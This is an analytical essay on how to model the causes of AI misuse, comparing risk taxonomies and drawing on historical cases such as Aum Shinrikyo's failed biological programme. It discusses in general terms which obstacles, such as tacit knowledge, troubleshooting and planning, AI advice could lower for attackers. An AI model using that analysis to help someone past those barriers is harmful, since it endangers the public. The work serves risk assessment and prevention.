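A factor can be nearly necessary or nearly sufficient. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined probabilities that measure how close a factor is to being either, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to estimate them from data.

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm did happen.
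- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that the harm would have happened with the factor, given that the factor was absent and the harm did not happen.

Let p1 be the probability of harm with the factor and p0 the probability without it. Under assumptions explained below, the formulas are:

Probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

Probability of sufficiency = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

Suppose 4 of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with an AI system, and 1 of 1,000 similar people succeeds without it. The success rate is 0.004 with the system (p1) and 0.001 without it (p0). The probability of necessity is 0.003 / 0.004, or 75%. The probability of sufficiency is 0.003 / 0.999, or about 0.3%.

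If someone succeeds with the AI system, there is a 75% chance that they would have failed without it. If someone fails without the system, there is only a 0.3% chance that they would have succeeded with it, because most people who fail also lack other things they need. A critic could therefore make the system look decisive by quoting only the 75%, and a developer could make it look harmless by quoting only the 0.3%.

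The 75% applies only to successful attackers who used the AI system. Five attackers succeeded across both groups, and two of them would have succeeded without the system, so removing it would have prevented three of the five successes, or 60%.

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often accepted a relative risk (p1 divided by p0) above two as a criterion for legal responsibility. Under the formula for necessity, a relative risk of two gives a 50% probability of necessity, so above two, the harm more likely than not would not have happened without the factor. By this standard, if an AI system more than doubles an attacker's chance of success and the attack succeeds, the system was probably necessary.

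The formulas depend on two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that people with and without the factor would have done equally well in the same circumstances. But attackers who seek out an AI system may be more determined than those who don't. If 2 in 1,000 of those who seek one out would have succeeded without it, the probability of necessity is 50% rather than 75%.

The formulas also assume that the factor never prevents harm. An AI system might prevent harm if it gives bad advice that ruins a workable plan, or if its developer notices a user's questions and calls the police. Suppose the system would stop the one person in 1,000 who could have succeeded alone. All four successes among its users would then have depended on it, and the probability of necessity would be 100%. Tian and Pearl show that if a factor can prevent harm, the formula for necessity gives only a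 lower limit. In the example, the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 100%, provided there is no confounding. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025), for instance, still uses bounds of this kind.

For mass attacks, p1 and p0 must come from expert judgement or from experiments on parts of the task, and the results can be no better than those inputs. Calculating both probabilities is still worthwhile, because people easily slip from "he could not have done it without AI" to "anyone with AI could do it".

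### The objection from human choice

People are less predictable than short-circuits. An attacker who has everything he needs may lose his nerve, and one who lacks something may find a workaround that no analyst thought of. If so, no set of conditions guarantees an attack, and hardly any condition is strictly necessary. The philosopher Michael Scriven, whom Mackie quotes, had already objected that there are virtually no known sufficient conditions, because human or accidental interference is almost always possible. Ladkin, who writes about accident analysis, adds that human decisions often help explain an accident without causing it in the way that physical events do.

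Mackie replies that a set of conditions only has to suffice within the causal field. A nuclear explosion just after the short-circuit would also have prevented the house fire, but a fire investigator need not list its absence. This reply works less well for attacks. Nuclear explosions have little to do with how houses normally catch fire, but second thoughts, arrests and worried relatives are ordinary reasons for an attack to fail. An analyst who placed them outside the field would ignore much of what prevention relies on.

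A defender of the model can also appeal to the epidemiologists' unspecified component, and say that whenever a complete set fails to produce an attack, some unknown component must have been missing. This reply is too easy, because no evidence could count against it.

It is better to drop the claim that a complete set of components guarantees success, but keep the rest of the structure. A complete set then makes success possible but not certain, since attackers may lose their nerve, make mistakes or be arrested. Suppose that attackers who have every component of the AI route succeed 5% of the time, and that without the AI advice their chance by that route falls to zero. If 60% of successful attacks follow the AI route and those attackers have no substitute, removing the advice prevents 60% of successful attacks, just as it would if a complete set always worked.

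This structure rules out models that add up a score for each factor. Suppose an analyst gives intent, skill and materials up to three points each. A man with full intent and skill but no materials would total six, and so would a man with two points for each factor, although only the second man could carry out an attack. Multiplying the points gives the first man zero, as it should if all three factors are necessary, and the second man eight.

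Analysts should be careful, however, about assigning zero probability to success when a condition is missing. "Nobody can do this without expert training" often means only that nobody has found a way yet, and a new AI system may provide one. An analyst who calls a condition necessary should note the date and the substitutes she considered. If an unlisted route is plausible, she should enter a small probability instead of zero, because even a one in 10,000 chance amounts to one expected success if 10,000 people try.

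## Choosing the categories of factors

A single attack can depend on dozens of conditions, and analysts have to group them before they can see what is missing. AI developers usually group risks by type of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of their safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. These categories separate a poisoning from a cyberattack, although both may depend on the same kind of grudge and the same lax safeguards. A causal framework needs categories that separate the conditions within an attack.

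Several schemes offer such categories, but they differ in where they put the parts of the invented case: the man's wish to kill, the AI system's sound plan, the supplier's refusal, the man's poor handling and his sister's call to the police.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

Researchers of war and crime were categorising threats long before AI. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed the threat one state sees in another as the other state's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. Because the two are multiplied, a state that lacks either weapons or hostile intent poses no threat. Security analysts often add opportunity as a third factor, meaning the circumstances that let someone who is willing and able go ahead.

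The man's wish to kill is intent, and his poor handling of materials is a lack of capability. The supplier's check and the sister's alertness both reduce his opportunity. The AI system's plan adds to his capability, its public sale gives him an opportunity, and its help may have strengthened his intent if it made the attack look feasible. Because the AI system has no category of its own, an analyst can use the same scheme for attacks with and without AI, which helps in estimating the baseline risk. But the factors a developer could change are spread across all three categories.

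Criminologists have a similar triad. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* that a direct attack on a person or property requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. Crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War while many social conditions improved, which they explained by people spending more time away from home, leaving houses unguarded, and by valuable goods becoming easier to carry. Crime could therefore rise even if no more people were inclined to commit it.

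Guardians in this theory include neighbours and relatives as well as police, so the sister is one. The supplier is another. The requirement of a shared time and place fits AI misuse less well, since a cyberattack can reach a target on another continent. The idea of a guardian fits better. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for dangerous use, but nobody can watch a downloaded copy.

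Both triads are good at showing how an attack can be stopped, because every category in them is necessary. But "opportunity" can easily become as uninformative as "environment" in the cancer example, so it should be defined as something specific, such as materials, access and unguarded targets.

### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a scheme made for AI, which the laboratory developed with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It has three headings:

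- The **deployment environment** is the setting in which the AI system operates and the resources available there.
- The **threat source** is whoever or whatever might turn the system to harm.
- The **enabling capability** is what the system can do, both in the dangerous field and in general skills such as reasoning and coding.

Shanghai AI Lab holds that threats arise through specific combinations of factors from the three categories. It uses these combinations to set "red lines" (intolerable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes). Every scenario therefore needs a factor from each category, but the factors within a category are alternatives. For example, the threat source could be a lone attacker or a state.

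In the invented case, the man is the threat source and the system's planning ability is the capability. His account, his equipment, the supplier and the sister belong to the environment. His clumsiness has to count as a feature of the threat source because "capability" here refers to the AI system, whereas in the older scheme it counts against capability. Anyone who merges documents from security analysts and AI researchers should check whose capability each entry describes.

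A threat source can be a person, a tendency of a model or a social condition. AI45Lab's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a different source for each of four kinds of risk. Misuse comes from external malicious actors, loss of control from a model's propensity to undermine control, accidents from human error or the model's misjudgement, and systemic risk from a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions. Such a broad category is convenient for a framework that covers all AI risk, but an analyst of misuse should keep it for people and put social conditions elsewhere.

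Testing has not given the three headings equal weight. For a cyber test of 40 hacking-contest tasks, Shanghai AI Lab described the environment as an isolated computer with standard tools and internet access, and the threat source as a malicious actor with some knowledge, and kept both the same for every model. It calculated each model's safety score as one minus the share of tasks solved, so the model that solved the most tasks in July 2025, a quarter of them, scored 0.75. The score would not change if the number of attackers doubled or every target improved its defences, so a result like this measures capability but not the other two parts of the scheme.

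Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the tests because of a change in the environment. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, showing that openly available models handled about a third of all its text by late 2025. They think this shift has changed the threat model, and it could do so even if no model had become more capable. They also concede that in some areas they use benchmark scores as a stand-in for real uplift, because nobody has done comprehensive studies with human users.

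### The European list of risk sources

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for providers of the most advanced models. It covers four systemic risks, which Chin lists as CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also names possible sources of such risks, including a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools, access and permissions allow it to do in its setting). The remaining sources concern the context in which people obtain and use the model.

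"Risk source" is a term from general risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a risk source as an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. The European list is a checklist of places to look for such sources. An analyst who multiplied its headings together would be assuming that an attack needs a source of every type, which the definition does not imply.

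In the invented case, the AI system's skill at planning is a capability, and its readiness to answer some of the man's questions is a propensity. If the system could also send messages and place orders for him, that would be an affordance. The man himself appears only as context. The Code has an entry for the balance between offence and defence, which includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. That one entry covers most of what the scheme of intent, capability and opportunity contains.

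This division is sensible for a company that has to comply with the Code, because the company can retrain its model, restrict the model's tools or delay its release, but can't reform the man or inspect his supplier. The same list would be nearly useless to a police force. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the chapter, from the perspective of a hypothetical developer.

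*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and give less systematic attention to affordances and context. This can hide a large change in risk. Suppose a developer gives an unchanged model permission to write to businesses on a user's behalf. The man in the earlier example of higher throughput can now approach 500 suppliers in a week, although the model would score the same as before on a test of its knowledge.

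### Capability, domain knowledge and affordance

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. It divides the origins of AI risk into three "source aspects". Capabilities are abilities to perform tasks, such as reasoning or planning. Domain knowledge is expertise in a field such as biology or network security. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system act. A fourth category, impact domains, covers what is harmed, including individuals, society and the biosphere.

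Separating capability from knowledge is useful because developers may be able to limit and test them separately. A developer might withhold material on a dangerous subject from a model's training and leave its reasoning intact. A quiz can measure knowledge, but testing planning requires a longer task. The separation is imperfect, because a model that reasons well and can search the web may find what its developer left out. In that case, web access, which is an affordance, has replaced domain knowledge.

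Wisakanto and colleagues allow such overlaps on purpose, because they would rather list a hazard twice than miss it. For the same reason, they give up some depth on each threat, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Their taxonomy narrows over five levels, from the four broad categories down to individual hazards, and they expect each assessor to add more hazards at the lowest level. Overlap does little harm while people are searching for hazards, but they have to remove it before adding up probabilities, or they will count the same attack twice.

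One method for searching the categories is called bottleneck analysis. An assessor holds every aspect of the system fixed except one, raises that one to its highest plausible level and asks what new harm becomes possible. (Elsewhere, "bottleneck" usually means the step that takes up most of an attacker's effort or stops most attempts.) The method works well when an attacker lacks only one thing. But the man in the invented case lacked both materials and practical skill, so an assessor who varied one condition at a time would wrongly conclude that better coaching and a lax supplier are each harmless.

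Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add an analysis of pairs of aspects. In one example they give, logical reasoning, detailed security knowledge and privileged access to a system together allow attack planning that no two of them would. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because thirty aspects form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The researchers recommend looking for the larger combinations among threats that people have already recorded or imagined.

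The categories are thus a mixture. An attack may need all three source aspects, or only one. The man's motive, his clumsiness and his sister are not source aspects at all, and enter only as steps on the path from the AI system to the harm. For misuse, that path reduces to a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

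Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 10% chance that someone misuses it within a year if it does, and a 2% chance that the misuse then causes a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.16% chance of such a catastrophe a year. The three factors don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the ones before it. All three are necessary, because if any of them is zero, the product is zero.

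The formula is easy to remember, but it lumps distinct factors together. The middle term includes intent, access and refusals, and the last includes materials, practical skill, detection and medical care. Two analysts could agree on 2% but recommend different precautions, because one trusts the suppliers and the other trusts the hospitals. The formula also covers only harm that involves the model, so the baseline needs a separate estimate.

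### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions before he traces how it unfolds:

| Dimension | What it records | Value for CBRN misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause the harm | Intentional |
| Competency | Whether harm comes from the model's success or its failure | Competent |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI systems or both cause it | Humans |
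| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes run in a direct chain or through feedback | Linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm spills over to outsiders | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct or a knock-on effect | First-order |

Dimensions such as "linearity" describe a whole risk rather than the conditions, such as having materials, that combine to produce it. They also do little to distinguish between types of misuse. Chin gives cyber offence and CBRN the same values on every dimension except entity, which differs because AI systems could in theory carry out a cyberattack without any human involvement.

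The dimensions are more useful for separating misuse from other dangers and for suggesting broad responses. Intentional risks call for customer identity checks and efforts to disrupt malicious use, while unintentional ones call for accountability and study of past failures. Some of the values are debatable, such as internalised reach, which Chin defines as harm that stays mostly with those directly involved. The victims of a mass attack are usually strangers to both the attacker and the developer. Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

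The pathways are closer to a causal account. Each begins with a hazard, usually a capable model, leads to an event such as the release of a weapon, and ends in a consequence. The invented case would run from the system's advice to the man's purchase, preparation and attack, and then the deaths. It stopped at the purchase, and the preparation would have failed too. Every step is necessary for that pathway, but another attacker might take a different one. Chin presents each pathway as a single example and attaches no probabilities. The pathways help people see where a measure would act, either upstream on the model or downstream on the damage.

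### What each scheme includes

| Scheme | Actors | Models | Defences | Society | How the categories combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, capability, opportunity | Motive and skill | No category of their own | Under opportunity | No category | All necessary |
| Cohen and Felson's triad | Motivated offender | No category | Capable guardian | Habits that leave targets unguarded | All necessary |
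| Shanghai AI Lab | Threat source | Enabling capability | Under environment | Under environment, or as the source of systemic risk | Headings all necessary, entries alternatives |
| EU Code of Practice | One entry under context | Capabilities, propensities, affordances | Weak safeguards, balance of offence and defence | Under context | Descriptive |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Steps on the pathway | Capability, domain knowledge, affordance | Steps on the pathway | Impact domains | A mixture |
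| Chin | Intent and entity | Competency, and the hazard on the pathway | Measures along the pathway | Reach and order, with geopolitics as a separate risk | Dimensions descriptive, steps necessary for one pathway |

The schemes from security and criminology describe attackers in detail but have no category for an AI model. The newer AI schemes split the model into fine categories, and most of them cover the attacker only briefly. Defences get the least coverage, and only Cohen and Felson make the guardian a main category, even though a supplier and a sister protected the city in the invented case. An analyst who adopts any of the AI schemes for misuse should add at least a heading for defences outside the developer's control.

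### Where background conditions belong

Some conditions that can raise the risk of misuse aren't specific to any one attack. For example, developers compete, companies release model weights for anyone to download, and public health services run short of staff. These conditions act at different points.

Competition between developers affects the risk of misuse through the decisions they make. A company that fears losing its lead may shorten its tests or release a model before its safeguards are ready. If it would have done the same without competition, competition has not raised the risk by this route. Listing "competition" beside "weak safeguards" as an equal factor would count the same effect twice. Chin treats the international AI race as a risk in its own right, which leads to war through geopolitical tension. For misuse, however, competition belongs in the list as a cause of weak safeguards.

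Releasing a model's weights openly changes several factors at once, because the developer gives up control over access, safeguards and monitoring. The release is a choice for the company making it but a background condition for every other developer, whose own refusals may achieve less because an attacker can switch to the open model.

**Weak public health** does little to help an attacker prepare, but it can raise the death toll once an attack has begun. Suppose an attack would kill 600 people in a city with good hospitals and 1,500 in a city without them. If the threshold for a catastrophe is 1,000 deaths, poor hospitals are part of the set of conditions sufficient to cause one. If the threshold is 50, the attack is a catastrophe in either city, and poor hospitals only make it more severe.

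An analyst can place a background condition by asking which factor closer to the harm it works through, and whether the condition would still matter if that factor stayed fixed. If the condition would no longer matter, she can record it as a cause of that factor. If it would still matter, it must have another route to the harm, and that route needs its own entry.

Including background factors makes the scheme less simple than recording only the nearer ones, but it captures shared causes that can make several defences fail together. Suppose an attacker succeeds only if both the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring fail. Each independently fails 10% of the time in calm periods and 50% of the time during a race, and the two periods are equally common. Both defences then fail together 13% of the time, the average of 1% in calm periods and 25% during a race. Ignoring the race and multiplying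 each defence's average failure rate of 30% would give only 9%.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the danger from new technology depends partly on a background condition. He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. So far none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One would have been black if physics had made nuclear weapons easy for individuals to build. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the background condition, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

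The social condition has three parts. States have limited ability to stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has limited ability to solve problems that require states to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Catastrophe requires both the technology and the social condition. A weapon that is easy to make would do no harm in a world where nobody wanted to use it or where anyone who tried was always stopped, and today's weak policing is survivable because such weapons are hard to make.

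Bostrom's structure matches a sufficient set with a technological and a social component, except that the result is very likely rather than certain. It also shows why the social component needs its own category. With only the technology in the framework, the only apparent remedy would be to prevent or delay the invention. Bostrom also considers social remedies, namely much stronger preventive policing and global governance, though he recognises that the surveillance involved could serve a tyranny.

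Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is too coarse to organise ordinary misuse factors. He sets devastation at a level such as the death of 15% of the world's population, far above the thresholds that developers use, and the three parts of his social condition don't obviously cover factors such as a hospital or a licence check. The hypothesis is more useful as a reminder to ask what a model's release would mean in a society with weaker policing or more people who want to kill.

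### Drawing the boundaries

Categories should group factors by who can act on them and what can be measured. Two factors belong in separate categories if different people can change them or if observing them requires different tests. If the same people would change both and one test covers both, separating them adds work with little benefit.

Applied to misuse, the rule gives a list like this one:

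| Category | Who can change it | What someone can measure | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aims | Families, social services, police | Reported threats and foiled plots | His wish to kill |
| Attacker's own skill and resources | Few people directly | How volunteers perform without AI | His poor handling |
| Model capability | The developer | Results with safeguards switched off | The sound plan |
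| Access and safeguards | The developer or the company running the model | Who can get an account, and how often harmful requests succeed | The paid account and the partial refusals |
| Materials and equipment | Suppliers and regulators | How many suppliers check licences | The rejected order |
| Detection and response | Police, hospitals, network defenders | Time from warning to action | The sister's call |
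| Background conditions | Governments, and developers acting together | Hospital capacity, time allowed for testing | None that decided the outcome |

The list separates the attacker's capability from the model's, which the older security scheme does not do. It also separates what the model can do from what its safeguards let a user obtain. A single test with safeguards on would mix the two, and the result would be out of date as soon as someone found a way past the refusals. Catalogues such as the MIT AI Risk Repository can help find omissions from the list.

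A causal framework should include any category of factors with a plausible pathway to severe harm, even if the category is hard to measure. How well a category can be measured should affect only how finely it is divided. For example, the framework should include the number of people who want to cause mass harm, because every attack depends on at least one such person, but it should note that nobody has a good way to measure this number.

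Different users will want different boundaries between categories. A hospital planner may need ten categories for the response and one for the model, while a developer may need the reverse. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this with "focused aggregation", which regroups the same assessed scenarios for different audiences. The equivalent for risk factors is to record them in fine detail, label each with who can change it and how to measure it, and let users group them as needed without changing the underlying list.

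A harder problem is that the rule can put factors that substitute for each other, such as an attacker's own training and an AI system's advice, in different categories because different people control them. If an analyst scored each category and multiplied the scores, an untrained attacker with an excellent AI adviser would get a zero for his own skill, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that he could do nothing. The categories help analysts decide where to look and whom to ask, but analysts still have to record which individual factors can replace each other and join them with "or".

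## Learning what helps and hinders attackers from past cases

Much of the evidence for what belongs in each category comes from past attacks and failed attempts. Terrorism researchers study groups that sought chemical or biological weapons, and groups that could have done so but didn't, to learn what helped or hindered each one. The same factor can be facilitating at one step and obstructive at another. For example, a strict leader may keep a weapons programme going for years but also frighten his scientists into hiding their failures.

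Much of this research tries to explain why large attacks are so rare. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, recalls that when he lectured on biological weapons, someone almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack if it was so easy. He was usually dissatisfied with his own answer. One reason large attacks are rare is that most violent groups never attempt one.

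### Why groups take up a weapon or leave it alone

The sociologist Everett Rogers identified five factors that influence whether people adopt new technologies for peaceful purposes. A 2017 framework for Europe combines these factors with findings about terrorists, and sorts the influences on non-state groups into six clusters: relative advantage, complexity, ideology, organisation, visibility and environment.

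Relative advantage is how a chemical or biological weapon compares with the alternatives, and it often compares poorly. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2016 that terrorists prefer firearms and explosives because they are available, simple and effective. A chemical or biological weapon takes money and people away from other attacks, may disgust a group's own supporters and can provoke a harsher response from the state. Besides killing, though, it can spread fear or disrupt an economy. The Rajneesh cult, which made people ill in Oregon to keep them from voting in a local election, avoided highly lethal agents partly so as not to attract attention.

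Complexity also deters groups, since they usually take the simplest route to their goals. Some chemical attacks are simple, but most of these have caused far less harm than the phrase "mass destruction" suggests. States took decades to make biological weapons even moderately predictable. The practical difficulties grow as attackers aim for more deaths.

Ideology can rule out a weapon before anyone considers how to make it. Many cultures share a taboo against using poison and disease as weapons, and treaties and national laws reinforce it. Even Islamic State, which advertised its other atrocities, was reluctant to claim chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq. The taboo could weaken if such attacks continue.

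A group's organisation affects whether it can carry out its ideas. Decentralised movements tend to produce many ideas but execute them badly, while centralised ones coordinate better but may innovate less. A serious weapons programme needs suppliers, specialists and time, which a lone attacker rarely has. Ellis and colleagues found that 76% of lone-wolf attacks in Europe killed nobody, and those attackers mostly used ordinary weapons.

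Visibility matters because nobody can adopt a weapon they have never thought of. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second-in-command of al-Qaeda, reportedly said that the organisation became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how cheap they were to produce. Public warnings about AI misuse could have the same effect, which is a reason to leave specifics out of them.

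The last cluster, environment, covers room to experiment, the target's preparations and chance opportunities. The FBI stopped an American extremist group that planned to poison water supplies, and with more time the group might have found a more effective method. The Tamil Tigers used chlorine in Sri Lanka in 1990 because it was available when they urgently needed a weapon.

Most of these influences favour crude, opportunistic chemical attacks over sophisticated weapons, because crude attacks need less skill, coordination and time undetected. The clusters overlap and differ in importance, so they can't simply be added up. The framework doesn't rule out an amateur succeeding by luck. It also describes the most likely attacks, most of which would fall well below any threshold for catastrophe.

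### Motives and capabilities

In 2004 Bale and Ackerman reviewed the literature on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*. They multiplied motivations by capabilities, much as Singer had. They called the formula far too simplistic but thought it identified the essential factors. They complained mainly that other analysts inferred intention from capability. For every article about why terrorists might want such weapons, they counted dozens of assessments almost entirely about technical matters.

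Motives and capabilities also influence each other. A leader fixated on a biological attack may put off other operations to acquire the ability to carry one out, while a group that happens to include computer experts may be drawn to cyberattacks. An AI adviser could therefore increase both, by supplying skill and making an attack look achievable.

Bale and Ackerman also explain why most groups of the Cold War period held back. Nationalist groups lived among people whom the state might punish in retaliation, and they wanted sympathy abroad. Left-wing groups usually attacked particular "class enemies" and claimed responsibility. Yet some of those groups wanted to provoke state repression, and a chemical attack would probably have done so. Bale and Ackerman admit they find this restraint hard to explain. Religious groups that care only about their own members or their god may have fewer inhibitions,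 although many religious groups still hope to win over other believers.

A group's motive also includes how many people it wants to kill. If dozens or hundreds would be enough, explosives are usually easier and less risky than a weapon of mass destruction. A group is almost certain to seek such a weapon only if it wants to kill hundreds of thousands. Defining a catastrophe by a higher death toll therefore leaves fewer people who want to attempt one.

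Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, attributes the small number of attempts at WMD terrorism to practical constraints, which limit what a group can do, and strategic constraints, which affect whether the weapon would serve its aims. Forest stresses that both can change and that governments can influence a group's decision. A group's past restraint is therefore weak evidence about its future behaviour if its supporters, rivals or access to expertise have changed.

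### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the motive and unusual resources. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to hasten it, apparently after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won very few votes. By then its members had already killed several people, including a lawyer and his family.

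The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project, and the researchers interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises their findings on the biological programme. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built facilities for them. The programme's head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult released biological material several times in the early 1990s but apparently harmed nobody.

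The cult's chemical programme did kill 20 people, in nerve gas attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Even these attacks fell short of the thresholds that AI developers use. Bale and Ackerman give 12 deaths for the Tokyo attack, and of the 5,510 people who went to medical facilities, more than 4,400 had no symptoms of exposure.

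Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several causes would have prevented success. The cult probably never obtained an agent that could do serious harm. If it had, Aum would have faced further obstacles, like the man in the invented case. It would probably have struggled to produce the agent, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and its crude methods would have spread it poorly.

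One thing Aum lacked was **tacit knowledge**, which people gain through practice and by working with others who have it, and which is hard to write down. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's leading biologist had specialised in viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. He would still have scored highly for expertise on most lists of risk factors because of his qualifications.

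Tacit knowledge spreads between colleagues, so a group's organisation determines how much of it members can use. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme's success depends on how its managers organise the work and on its social environment. Secrecy hinders programmes by restricting the exchange of knowledge. She developed this account in a later book, using the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes. Reviewers in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, noted that she drew on anthropology and business-school case studies.

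Aum had these organisational problems. CNAS reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. The cult went ahead with releases after its own tests had shown no effect. Besides better technical advice, the members needed someone to report bad news and a leader who would listen to it.

Fear of discovery was itself an obstructive factor. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons facility on the site. According to a senior member, the cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team considered the policing "remarkably lax" overall, but even this limited pressure stopped the programmes several times.

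### What one failure can prove

Aum had intent, money, staff, scientific training, premises and several years to work, and its biological attacks still failed. This one case is enough to show that those conditions, even together, do not guarantee a biological attack with mass casualties. It also counts against the weaker claim that a group with such resources would very probably succeed, though one case is not enough to estimate how improbable success was.

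Aum's failure can't show that any condition it lacked was necessary for success. Aum lacked hands-on skill, but it was also poorly managed and had periodic trouble with the police. Another group without that skill might recruit someone who had it, find a different route or be luckier.

The case also doesn't show that the conditions Aum had were necessary. The FBI concluded that one American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If that is right, a deadly small-scale biological attack requires neither a large organisation nor wealth like Aum's. The letters were neither meant nor able to cause mass casualties, so it remains an open question whether a catastrophic attack would require either.

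The cult's chemical and biological programmes offer a better comparison than two unrelated groups would, because they shared a leader, ideology and funds and faced the same police force. Only the chemical programme killed people, and a lack of will or money is unlikely to explain why. But the chemists also had more suitable skills and could buy the equipment and materials they needed on the open market. The comparison therefore supports the importance of tacit knowledge but doesn't show how much of the difference it explains.

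### Which obstacles AI advice could lower

AI advice would have helped Aum with some of its problems more than with others.

| Obstacle | In Aum's case | What AI advice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | The leading biologist had trained in a different specialty | Explain an unfamiliar field and find gaps in a plan |
| Hands-on skill | Members lacked practice with bacteria | Answer questions during the work, within the limits of what a user notices and reports |
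| Troubleshooting | The cult persisted through repeated errors | Suggest likely reasons for a failure sooner |
| Planning | Ambitious projects received little sustained attention | Break a project into tasks and keep track of them |
| Materials | The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably for fear of being traced | Little through advice alone |
| Group discipline | Leaders hid bad news from Asahara | Replace some specialists, but not make a leader listen |
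| Moral restraint | Earlier killings had worn it down | Little directly, though success may look more achievable |
| Policing | Arrests interrupted the work | Shorten preparations, but leave records that a provider or the police could find |

AI could strengthen or weaken a covert group's discipline. Such groups have trouble sharing knowledge because each specialist they add might talk. If an AI system replaced two specialists, the group would have fewer people to recruit and fewer secrets to protect. But members could also rely more on confident advice that none of them could check.

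George Mason University (2024) summarised Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI doesn't overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise. This objection is stronger for a specialised design tool than for an assistant that can explain both the tool and its errors. It remains strong where the problem is a lack of manual skill, as it was for the man in the invented case. Because AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, controlled laboratory trials are a better guide than the Aum case to how much practical skill current systems can replace.

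Aum's failure had several causes, and people can use this to argue for either a small or a large effect from AI. Suppose a group must overcome four independent obstacles and has a 10% chance of overcoming each. Its chance of overcoming all four is 0.01%. If AI advice raises the chance to 50% for two of them, the total rises to 0.25%, which is 25 times as high but still very low.

### The dispute over AI and terrorist capability

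In 2026, sceptical terrorism researchers argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without greatly increasing what they can do. Their main evidence is how terrorists have responded to earlier technologies. Terrorists were quick to use newspapers, television and social media, because terrorism is partly a form of communication, but they have preferred cheap, familiar means such as knives and vehicles for the attacks themselves. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

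The sceptics also point to earlier warnings. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction also helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Exaggerating a threat can therefore do harm, as well as take money and attention from more likely ones. So far, the sceptics say, terrorists have used generative AI mostly for propaganda, translation and similar work, with little visible effect on attacks.

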